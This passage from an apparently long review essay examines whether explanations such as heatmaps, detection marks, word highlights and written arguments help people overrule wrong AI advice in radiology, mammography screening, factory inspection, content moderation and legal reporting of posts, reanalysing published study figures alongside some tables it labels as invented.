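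With heatmaps, radiologists followed the AI's correct advice more often (82.1% of the time, against 72.4% without them) but overruled its wrong advice less often (50.8%, against 57.7%). The published detection rate and balanced accuracy imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 50 images, missing two with lesions and flagging three without. The drop in overruling is therefore about a third of an image per radiologist, and chance could easily explain it.

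Overruling the AI less often does not necessarily mean worse judgement, either. On those averages, d′, which accounts for false alarms as well as detections, rises from 0.79 without heatmaps to 0.94 with them. With heatmaps, the radiologists became more willing to agree with the AI, and were perhaps slightly better at judging when to agree. That willingness helps while the AI is usually right, but if a new scanner or disease made the AI wrong more often, it would lead them to accept more wrong answers.

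Senoner and colleagues also ran a factory experiment in 2021, with more encouraging results. At a Siemens plant in Switzerland, 48 experienced workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, spending about ten seconds on each. Balanced accuracy was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without. Workers with heatmaps found 93.0% of the defective boards and overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with 82.0% and 86.4% for workers without them (p = 0.007 for the difference in overruling). Here too, however, the published rates imply only five wrong outputs.

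The circuit-board heatmaps, by contrast, marked places where a board deviated from a faultless one, so a worker could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing. It is much harder to tell what a shadow on a lung is by looking at it again. The benefit did not depend much on expertise, since laypeople recruited online gained 6.3 points of balanced accuracy on the same task and the factory workers gained 7.7. That suggests the heatmaps mainly saved people from searching the whole board.

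A display that shows how a board deviates from a good one could in principle reveal a defect nobody has seen before, because it needs no list of known faults. The experiment did not test this, since the defects were missing, wrong or faulty components on products the workers knew well.

### False explanations for good advice

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the advice was bad and the heatmap accurately showed why. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested the opposite, sound advice with a wrong explanation. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the factors behind each dose, such as recent blood glucose readings. For ten cases, they kept the recommended dose but shuffled the list so that it attributed effects to the wrong factors. Experts checked that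 none of the shuffled items could pass for a rare but plausible clinical situation.

Eight clinicians took part. In the main study, which used 40 other patients and genuine explanations, their average error against an expert panel's dose was 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 when they saw the recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose at each stage, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. With the shuffled explanations, the benefit weakened and in some cases reversed, and the four junior clinicians were the most susceptible.

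He and colleagues read this as evidence that poor explanations can disrupt good decisions. The sample is tiny, and their measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence. A clinician who became less confident after noticing that an explanation was nonsense would therefore score lower, even though reviewers should notice such problems. The result does show that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation as well as its presence, which makes it harder to argue that the clinicians shown biased heatmaps didn't look at them.

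*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which experience also mattered. Explanations written by a language model made laypeople more prone to over-reliance, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Experienced physicians know more, so a bad explanation is more likely to contradict something they know. They would lose some of that advantage with a truly new condition.

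Other recent trials that varied both whether the advice was correct and whether it came with an explanation have found that explanations help little when the advice is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but the researchers caution against reading this as an improved ability to tell good advice from bad.

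*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, had a more hopeful result. When both the readers and the AI had answered incorrectly, seeing the explanation for the AI's answer moved readers towards the correct one. The researchers think explanations can prompt people to reconsider their own reasoning. This fits the hopeful argument, but the participants were laypeople, and the study did not separate unfamiliar errors from familiar ones.

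In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several ways of explaining a diagnosis. Half of them trusted false diagnoses across the methods tested. The physicians preferred a box drawn around the suspect area together with a written report.

Reviews also find mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* compares 13 studies, of which five found that explanations improved clinicians' performance, six found no effect and two found harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and similar methods tended to improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but the effect on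 their decisions was less clear. Explanations based on examples or concepts had somewhat better results.

### The patients missing from the tests

All of these experiments need cases with agreed answers, which tends to exclude unusual ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, followed by an AI's heatmap and then its diagnosis. The images came from patients at an Australian hospital. To protect privacy, they included no rare abnormalities that could readily identify someone, which also excluded the conditions a reviewer is least likely to have seen before.

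The hospital was a new setting for the AI, which had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations from there. Its feedback improved accuracy in most situations, but not when the AI was wrong. These failures were new for the model, but the reviewer nearly always had to answer the ordinary question of whether a bone was broken.

Random sampling would have left out most rare conditions anyway. Rainey and colleagues drew their 21 examinations at random from 268, and each participant saw three. If a condition appears in one examination in 200, a random set of 21 has about a 10% chance of including it, and each participant has a 1.5% chance of seeing it. Researchers who want to study such cases have to select them deliberately.

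The question put to reviewers can also exclude novel findings. Senoner and colleagues asked radiologists only whether a lung lesion was visible, so a radiologist who spotted something else had no way to report it. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians about three common causes of respiratory failure, so the diseases were familiar even though the biased models were new to them.

Sümer and colleagues picked five syndromes that most geneticists have seen in person, and three specialists confirmed that every photograph showed a fairly typical case. More than 7,000 rare diseases exist, but the model could only answer with one of these five syndromes or "unaffected". A child with any other syndrome would have received a wrong answer, along with a heatmap of the face. The researchers' full collection included 1,167 photographs of people with other syndromes, but the geneticists saw none of them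 in the test.

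## Cancers that detection software fails to mark

In most of the heatmap experiments, clinicians had something on the screen to question when the model was wrong. Software that searches mammograms (breast X-rays) can also fail by leaving a cancer unmarked. Radiologists know the disease well, but this failure is novel in the sense that nothing on the display reveals it.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software looks for features such as masses and small calcium deposits, scores how suspicious each one is, and marks those above a threshold. A mark directs the eye much as a heatmap does, but it is the software's output rather than an explanation of why the software marked that spot. Experiments with marks are therefore evidence about attention and reliance, and only indirectly about explanations.

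### Why rare cancers are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found evidence of this low-prevalence effect among experts. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, so that about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had gone unnoticed in the clinic.

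The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. Laboratory research suggests that people who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

Radiologists rarely encounter a cancer that good detection software has failed to mark. If one mammogram in 200 shows cancer and the software marks nine cancers in ten, only one mammogram in 2,000 will show an unmarked cancer.

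### Correct, misplaced and missing marks

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, ran five experiments, each with 24 people who had no medical training. The researchers pasted images of tumours into real mammograms, and participants practised recognising them before the test. When participants had software, a red box surrounded the cancer in 60% of the images with cancer, appeared elsewhere in 20%, and was absent in the other 20%.

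The table gives the share of cancers that participants missed in the first four experiments. "Rare" means that 2% of images contained a cancer. In the "common" conditions, half the images contained a target. Participants in the last two rows searched for four cancers and four benign masses.

| Task | No software | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cancer, rare | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
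| One cancer, common | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Several masses, rare | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |
| Several masses, common | 8.5% | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% |

When participants searched for one rare cancer, they detected 89.8% of cases without software. With software, they detected 94.4% of the cancers it marked correctly but only 74.2% when it drew no box. Their overall detection rate with software, weighted by how often each situation occurred, was 88.5%, so the software gave them no benefit.

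Judging by the published standard errors, only the drop for cancers with no box is clearly larger than chance would explain. Different people worked with and without the software, and those with it searched 5,000 images for the rare cancer instead of 1,000, so boredom could account for part of the drop.

Kunar and colleagues conclude that a missing or misplaced mark is worse than having no software. When the software drew no box, participants were worse at telling images with masses from images without them than people without software were. A rough calculation from the average miss and false-alarm rates puts d′ at 1.4 with no box and 2.0 without software. The third row of the table seems to contradict the conclusion, because participants missed fewer cancers with no box (16.3%) than people without software did (20.0%). They missed fewer because they were readier to report a mass, which also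 raised their false-alarm rate on images with no mass and no box to 32.2%, compared with 13.1% for people without software.

Marks could cause these misses in at least two ways. A box may draw attention away from the rest of the image, or people may take the absence of a box as reassurance and stop looking. If distraction were the only cause, misplaced boxes would always do more harm than missing ones. That was the case when participants searched for several masses, but missing boxes did more harm when participants searched for one rare cancer, so both causes probably contribute.

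Marks also affected how participants judged the masses they found. In the fourth experiment, participants who reported a mass also had to say whether it was cancerous. They correctly classified 74% of the cancers they found when there was no box, but only 60% when the box was elsewhere. Kunar and colleagues suggest that participants assumed anything outside the box was probably benign.

The researchers had told participants that boxes could be missing or misplaced, so the failures were familiar in that respect, but this general warning did not prevent the misses. The participants were laypeople who often spent only a second or two on each image, whereas radiologists have years of training and take longer.

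### Film readers and unprompted cancers

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) suggests that professionals may be vulnerable too. Twenty UK film readers, mostly radiologists and radiographers, judged 60 cases using a commercial detection program. Thirty of the cases were cancers, including 20 that the researchers chose because the program had missed them. The readers did so badly that the researchers recruited 19 others to judge the same cases without software.

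The table shows how often readers correctly recalled a patient with cancer for further tests.

| Program's output for the cancer | Readers with software | Readers without software |
|---|---|---|
| No marks (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |
| Marks only in other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Correctly marked (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but the gap for cancers with no marks was still clear without them (33% against 54%).

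The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The group with software also did slightly worse on cancers the software marked correctly, where the marks should have helped. This suggests either that the groups differed in some other way or that readers with software were more reluctant to recall anyone.

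Readers with software also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy cases, so reluctance probably isn't the whole explanation. On unmarked cases, they wrongly recalled 6% of healthy patients, compared with 12% for readers without software. Combining those rates with the detection rates gives a d′ of about 0.75 with software and 1.07 without.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers were reassured by the absence of marks. The program placed about two marks on a typical case, so a case with none stood out as likely to be healthy. Some readers may have ended their search early. Others may have seen an abnormality and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it, although the program was designed to help readers find abnormalities, not to interpret them.

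All the readers with software had used the program in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers. Nobody told them that it missed two-thirds in the new set. Ten of the 20 later returned a questionnaire. Four thought the program had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Some experienced reviewers therefore did not notice that their software was much less reliable on these cases. This is worrying because the first sign of a novel failure may be a rise in errors that the display does not show.

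### Warnings and different displays

Later experiments with laypeople tested ways to keep the benefit of correct marks while reducing over-reliance. In 2022, participants who searched each image before seeing any marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks immediately. When the marks were optional, participants used them on only 34% of images. But searching first is not a complete solution, because the film readers in 2004 were also told to examine the films before seeing the program's output.

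In experiments in 2023, warning participants that an incorrect mark could make them miss a cancer had no detectable effect. A blunter message told participants that the marks were often incorrect and that they should ignore them. Participants who received this message missed fewer cancers than those told to use the marks when a mark was in the wrong place (p = 0.04), but there was no detectable difference for cancers with no mark (p = 0.45). When only 10% of images showed cancer, the blunter message reduced false alarms but not misses.

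A warning gives people a reason to doubt the marks they see, but they have nothing specific to question when an image is unmarked. The message that helped people price unusual apartments, by contrast, pointed out the odd feature.

In 2024, researchers replaced the marks with a single verdict beside the image. About 150 laypeople took part, and over-reliance persisted. It was worse when every image had a verdict, including "Cancer Absent", than when the software showed "Cancer Present" for suspected cancers and nothing otherwise. This second display also led to the fewest misses overall. No group worked without software, so the experiments can't show whether this display was better than none.

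### The Swedish screening trial

Evidence from actual screening is more favourable. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. Radiologists could see the software's marks only on mammograms that scored 8 to 10, and only after looking at the image without them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

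*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers and standard screening detected 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), reports that screening detected 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that AI reduced the number of readings by 44.2%.

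The detection percentages count a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it between screenings. The published rates imply about 82 of these interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Many of these would probably have gone undiagnosed for more than two years under standard screening. Finding them early may be valuable, but it doesn't show how radiologists treat cancers that the AI scores low.

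An overall gain can hide a loss on those cancers, just as the average in the first invented table hid the loss on novel failures. The numbers below are also invented, but their totals match the trial's detection rates.

| Cancers (invented data) | Number | Caught without software | Caught with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 850 | 663 (78%) | 748 (88%) |
| Not marked | 150 | 75 (50%) | 57 (38%) |
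| All | 1,000 | 738 (73.8%) | 805 (80.5%) |

Readers with software catch 67 more cancers in total than readers without it, but 18 fewer of the cancers the software doesn't mark. Even if they missed all 150 unmarked cancers, they would catch ten more overall than readers without software.

With these catch rates, the overall gain would disappear if the software left about 45% of cancers unmarked. If a new scanner or patient population pushed the share higher, the software would be harmful overall, even if readers behaved as before. In the film readers' test set, the software left 67% of the cancers unmarked.

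The trial provides some information about low-scored cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, analysed data from the first 80,033 women. In the AI group, radiologists found 208 cancers among mammograms that scored 10, 30 among those that scored 8 or 9, and only six among the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7. These counts don't include cancers that the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues list detection by age, breast density and cancer type among their outcomes, but not by AI score.

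A rough comparison gives no sign that radiologists in the trial neglected everything below the top score of 10. In earlier studies that applied the same AI version to past screenings, 10% to 13% of the cancers found at screening had scored below 10. In the trial, the share was 36 of 244, or about 15%. But most of those 36 cancers scored 8 or 9, so marks were available.

The low-prevalence effect should be strongest at the lowest scores. Radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, compared with one in 14 at a score of 10. They could also see the score as they read. Lång and colleagues intended to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", expecting that radiologists who knew the score would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. They acknowledge that over-reliance could grow over time.

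A fair test would compare how often the AI group and the control group missed cancers with low AI scores, but the original analysis did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms. Lång says in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) that the team is now doing this and checking whether the interval cancers were visible in retrospect. If the AI group missed more of the low-scored cancers, over-reliance on the AI would be only one possible cause, because those mammograms also had one reader instead of two.

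## Content moderation: unfamiliar comments and wrong legal labels

Online platforms receive far more comments than moderators can read, so moderators often write rules that act on comments automatically. On the discussion site Reddit, the AutoModerator tool can report every comment that contains a chosen word, such as a swear word. Such rules wrongly flag many harmless comments, because people also swear when they joke or complain about everyday annoyances.

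Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested a way to combine these rules with a model. A person chooses a keyword, and the system reports a comment only if it contains the keyword and the model predicts that it is toxic. Like an auditor, the person decides where to trust the model rather than checking each output. The experiment compared data that resembled the model's training data with data that did not, as Liu, Lai and Tan's study of defendants and biographies had done. It also included a prediction-only condition, which Liu, Lai and Tan's study lacked.

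### Writing rules for Wikipedia and Reddit

The researchers trained their model on about 70,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Participants then wrote rules for either 23,000 other Wikipedia comments or 22,000 Reddit comments. The model was much worse on Reddit. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its reports that are right with the share of toxic comments it finds, fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. Only 58% of the Reddit comments that the model scored as most likely to be toxic were actually toxic.

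The Reddit comments were new to the model, but Lai and colleagues note that the 240 crowdworkers who took part may have been more used to Reddit's style than to Wikipedia's. The crowdworkers did not know how accurate the model was on either dataset and had to judge that by searching for words and reading the comments that came up.

One group wrote rules without a model, as AutoModerator users do. A second group saw the model's prediction beside each comment. A third also saw highlights on the words behind each toxic prediction, and a fourth saw the highlights plus a list of the 15 words the model used most often on that dataset. The highlights were faithful to the model, because one part of it selects words and another predicts from those words alone.

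Each participant had to submit at least ten keywords. They earned ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless comments reported, so the best keywords appeared in many toxic comments and few harmless ones.

Lai and colleagues scored the rules in two ways. Let R be a participant's set of keywords, F(r) the number of comments that contain keyword r and that the model flags as toxic, and T(r) the number of those that really are toxic. Average precision gives every keyword equal weight:

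average precision = (1/|R|) × Σ T(r)/F(r), summed over the keywords r in R.

Union precision pools all the comments that the rules report and counts each comment once:

union precision = T(any keyword in R) / F(any keyword in R).

For the group without a model, F counts every comment that contains the keyword.

Average precision and union precision can differ widely. Suppose one keyword leads to 100 reports, 90 of them correct, and another leads to 1,900 reports, 950 of them correct. Average precision is (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%. If no comment contains both words, union precision is 1,040/2,000 = 52%. Only union precision shows when a single common but unreliable keyword spoils an otherwise good set of rules.

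Participants' rules made the model more precise on both datasets (p < 0.001). On Wikipedia, the three groups with a model also did better than the group without one. Explanations did not significantly improve the rules on either dataset.

On Reddit, average precision was about the same in every group (p = 0.864). But the global list lowered union precision compared with showing people only predictions (p = 0.028) or no model (p = 0.004). Highlights without the list made no significant difference.

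The explanations therefore had no clear benefit on familiar data, and one of them did harm on unfamiliar data. Sceptics would predict this pattern, but the evidence for it is modest. Each group had about 30 people, and the researchers did not directly test whether the list's effect differed between the datasets. They found that the effect of the display as a whole depended on the dataset, but that could be because the group without a model did poorly on the Wikipedia data.

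### Why an accurate list did harm

The list described the model correctly, since the researchers compiled it from the words the model used on Reddit. But it ranked words by how often the model used them, and a word can influence many predictions without making them reliable. On Wikipedia, most of the listed words picked out comments on which the model was more precise than usual, but only six of the 15 did so on Reddit.

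Lai and colleagues suggest that the list primed participants to adopt its words without carefully checking how the model performed on them. Consistent with this, participants who saw the list produced rules that overlapped far more with the model's most-used words. They also produced more rules per minute than participants who saw only predictions (p = 0.031). The prediction-only group performed the most searches and other actions, so the list may have saved time partly by replacing checks that would have exposed the weak keywords.

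The study's main example is a common swear word, which is a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but often harmless on Reddit. When writing rules for Reddit, 58.6% of people with the list chose the word, but it was not among the ten most popular keywords in the group without a model. This helps explain why people with the list did worse than people without a model, but not why they did worse than the prediction-only group, because 58.6% of that group also chose the word.

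Other choices must account for that difference. "Idiot" was on the list, although on Reddit the model was no more precise on comments containing it than on comments in general. About a third of people with the list chose it, while it was not in the top ten for the prediction-only group. The list also included one of the most reliable and common keywords on Reddit, but only 19 people with the list chose it, compared with 25 in the prediction-only group. These numbers are small and chance may have played a large part, so priming is a plausible but not established explanation.

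Participants do not seem to have realised how much worse the model was on Reddit. Their confidence in the model and in their own rules did not differ significantly between the two datasets.

A list ranked by reliability might have helped, but the researchers could measure reliability only because they had the correct label for every comment. A moderator facing a new kind of content doesn't have those labels. Lai and colleagues suggest using the model's own confidence instead, but their Reddit results cast doubt on this, because the model was often wrong there even when its scores were high.

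### Insults without an insulting word

Highlighted words are of limited help with new kinds of abuse. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) reports a 2018 experiment in which 480 people predicted how many others would find a Wikipedia comment toxic. They chose from four answers, ranging from a small minority to a large majority. The researchers picked comments that the model often got wrong, so that participants would have plenty of errors to catch.

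Accuracy was 52.5% for people who saw only the model's prediction and 52.4% for people who also saw highlights. The comments came from the same collection as the model's training data, so the highlights failed to help with ordinary errors, and unfamiliar data isn't needed to explain the result.

The highlights did change which mistakes people made. When participants saw highlights but no prediction, the share of judgements that underestimated a comment's toxicity rose from 27.6% to 35.3%, while the share that overestimated it fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues suspect that people focused on the highlighted words and neglected the rest of the comment. When participants also saw the prediction, highlights shifted mistakes in the same direction, but the shift was small enough that chance could explain it.

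The model highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so a reviewer who looks for highlights is in a similar position to a radiologist looking at an unmarked mammogram. Highlights made people somewhat more likely to disagree with the model when it classified a comment as toxic, and less likely to when it classified a comment as harmless.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that even a newer classifier missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments in a test on 4,000 comments. The toxic comments it missed tended to be indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context, while the harmless ones it wrongly flagged tended to contain emotional or political language. A reviewer can often dismiss a false alarm because the highlighted word is clearly innocent in context. But an insult made entirely of ordinary words gives the software nothing obvious to highlight, and people who invent new coded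 insults to avoid moderation have a strong incentive to use such words.

Written explanations can describe both the words in a post and what the post implies. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowdworkers to moderate 30 posts, 20 of which a classifier had misjudged. Compared with no explanation, explanations by experts raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, and explanations by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, raised it by 2.4 points.

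GPT-3.5 correctly explained only 60% of the subtly toxic posts. In one case, it described a toxic post as harmless, and 39.8% of the people who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

The experts' explanations show how much a correct reading can help, but the experts already knew what each post meant and could not have written the same explanation for an insult they did not recognise. The posts in this study were hard but not necessarily new. Some of the benefit may also have come from the verdict alone, since an explanation that a post "uses profanity without prejudice" practically states the verdict, and no group saw a prediction without an explanation.

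### Professional moderators at Snapchat

Crowdworkers may rely on explanations because they don't know the rules well. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) studied 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Each moderator judged 800 posts without explanations, 800 with a general description of the rule the post was said to break, and 800 with structured explanations that tagged parts of the post itself. For example, if a post compared immigrants to vermin, the tags would mark the target and the dehumanising comparison.

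Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, while general descriptions saved none. Neither kind significantly changed accuracy. Each set of 800 posts included 80 harmless posts with explanations that wrongly described them as breaking the rules, and 80 hateful posts with incorrect explanations. Accuracy did not change significantly on either group, which suggests that experienced moderators can use explanations to work faster without simply accepting them.

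Calabrese and colleagues did not compare familiar posts with unfamiliar ones, so their experiment does not show whether this holds for unfamiliar content. Afterward, 48% of the moderators said the posts differed from those they usually review, for example in slang and topic. Structured explanations slowed down only moderators who saw them in the first of the three rounds, perhaps because these moderators were still getting used to the posts.

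The moderators also said that slang, unknown words or symbols, and a lack of cultural context make them unsure in their normal work. A new form of abuse is likely to cause trouble in these cases. A tag can show that a phrase is supposed to be an insult, but a moderator who has never seen the phrase needs to know what it means. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding a free-text explanation for difficult posts, though they did not test one.

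### One legal label or arguments for several

The explanations so far either describe what the model used or justify its answer. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed an alternative, evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against several answers and recommends none of them. He argues that people who see competing possibilities are less likely to fixate on one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, discusses evaluative AI alongside another remedy for over-reliance, making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Participants in the third apartment experiment committed to an answer first, and showing them coefficients did no detectable harm.

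Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested how arguments for and against affect people reporting illegal posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content and requires users to give reasons. In Germany, Facebook's form asks people to choose from a long list of criminal provisions that most users know little about.

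The researchers recruited people in Germany and analyzed data from 450 of them. Each looked through an imitation social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, then chose a legal category for each illegal post. The illegal posts came from one of four categories: banned symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred, and drug sales.

A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one highlighted label with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several labels, with none selected in advance. Everyone with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

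In the group with arguments, wrong advice meant stronger arguments for the wrong label than for the others. Participants were therefore still exposed to the mistake and could follow the arguments to the wrong answer.

| Advice | Chose the right category, one label with a justification | Chose the right category, arguments for and against several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

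When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments for several labels were right 28 percentage points more often than people who saw one label. When the advice was correct, they were right 4.7 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. They also took longer on those reports, with a median of 236 seconds each compared with 204.

If the 4.7-point loss is real, the better format depends on how often the advice is wrong. Let e be that share. Showing arguments produces more correct reports overall when

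28e > 4.7(1 − e),

which means when e is above about 14%. With a more accurate AI, an organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the single label, even though its users would then catch far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

The experiment does not show that arguments are better than no explanation. No group saw a highlighted label without a justification, so it is impossible to tell whether the justification or the highlighting alone made people more likely to accept a wrong label. The other format's advantage could also come mostly from leaving the choice open rather than from the arguments. Sekwenz and colleagues do not report how often people without AI help chose the right category, so it is unclear whether either format was better than no AI help.

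Participants also wrote reasons for their reports, and two trained annotators rated the quality of those reasons. Ratings were similar in all three groups and no lower when the advice had been wrong. A platform employee who judged reports by their reasoning would therefore have had little warning that some cited the wrong law.

### Plausible errors and out-of-place errors

Sekwenz and colleagues used three kinds of wrong advice. A near miss was a closely related provision, such as incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred. An overbroad label was a related provision applied too broadly, such as defamation of religion for the same post. An out-of-scope label had nothing to do with the post, such as forgery of data.

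Near misses reduced accuracy most and out-of-scope labels least. The accuracies below are rough estimates calculated from the published odds ratios and group sizes, ignoring differences between the legal cases.

| Wrong advice | One label with a justification (estimate) | Arguments for and against (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 23% | 76% |
| Overbroad | 44% | 78% |
| Out of scope | 75% | 70% |

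The estimates suggest that people who saw one label usually accepted a wrong label that was close to the correct one, but rejected a label that was obviously wrong. People who saw arguments for several labels did about equally well with all three kinds of label.

Sekwenz and colleagues' figures suggest that the format with arguments had little or no advantage for out-of-scope labels, although the researchers write that it had an advantage for every kind of error. Arguments multiplied the odds of a right answer by 10.96 for near misses. For out-of-scope labels, the multiplier was 0.07 times as large, or about 0.8, where 1 would mean no effect. The uncertainty is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Their separate analysis of how far answers were from the right category also shows almost no difference between the formats for out-of-scope labels.

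The likely reason is that people can recognise an absurd label from general knowledge. Someone with no legal training can tell that a post calling for violence against refugees is not data forgery. Distinguishing incitement to hatred from incitement to crime takes legal knowledge, and a justification for the wrong provision can sound convincing. Arguments for the right provision give people something to compare that justification with. A lawyer would probably need that comparison less often.

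A strange error can therefore be easier to catch than a plausible one, even if nobody has seen it before. An experiment that confuses novelty with difficulty can be badly misleading. Suppose a researcher tests reviewers on familiar failures that are all near misses and novel failures that are all out of scope. Based on the estimates for a single label, reviewers would catch 23% of the familiar failures and 75% of the novel ones. The researcher might conclude that explanations work well for novel failures, even though the whole difference came from how plausible the errors were.

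Explanations would also mistakenly seem to fail on anything new if the novel failures were all plausible and the familiar ones absurd. A fair comparison needs novel and familiar failures that are equally plausible to someone who doesn't know about them. Sekwenz and colleagues varied plausibility but not familiarity, so their experiment is strong evidence that plausibility matters but provides little evidence about the effect of novelty.

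The failures that get past reviewers will tend to be plausible ones, because reviewers catch many of the absurd ones. An organisation that has only seen its reviewers reject absurd outputs may overestimate how well they would catch a new failure that looks reasonable.

Each participant with AI help also saw only one wrong and one correct piece of advice. Reviewers at work may see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one, which gives them more reason to trust a plausible label. The researchers excluded some people for reporting harmless posts, so the results are weak evidence on whether either format causes false alarms.

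### When the right answer is not on the list

Arguments for and against legal labels can cover only the labels on the list. If a post broke a law that wasn't listed, every argument would be about the wrong law, and a careful reader might still choose the listed law with the strongest argument.

A reviewer in that position needs a way to say that none of the labels fits, and must be willing to use it. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, the correct choice for the posts selling drugs was "Something else", because the form named no drug law. Of the people with AI help, 61 saw these posts. When the advice was wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between the legal categories overall, so people showed no sign of finding this choice especially hard. But drug dealing is a familiar crime, so these posts don't show what people would do with an offence they did not recognise.

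The researchers report separately on an option to route a post as out of scope. Among people who received out-of-scope advice, none of the 50 who saw arguments chose this option, and only two of the 44 who saw a single label did. The researchers suspect a problem with the interface or their measure. The option may also have been the wrong choice, since all of these posts were illegal.

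## Checking a language model's written reasons

Someone who reports an illegal post can't check a legal label without knowing the law. Logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) are easier to check, because a careful reader can work out the answer from the question itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's explanations raised error recovery on these questions from 27.5% to 47.5%, one of the best results so far for written explanations.

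### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Eighty science and engineering students each answered ten difficult LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the model got right and four that it got wrong, and they did not alter its answers. The students were in four groups of 20. One group saw only the model's answer. The other three also saw, respectively, an explanation by the model, an explanation by human experts, and the model's stated probability for each option.

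| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Since the model was right 60% of the time, accuracy is 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery. The model's explanations therefore raised accuracy by

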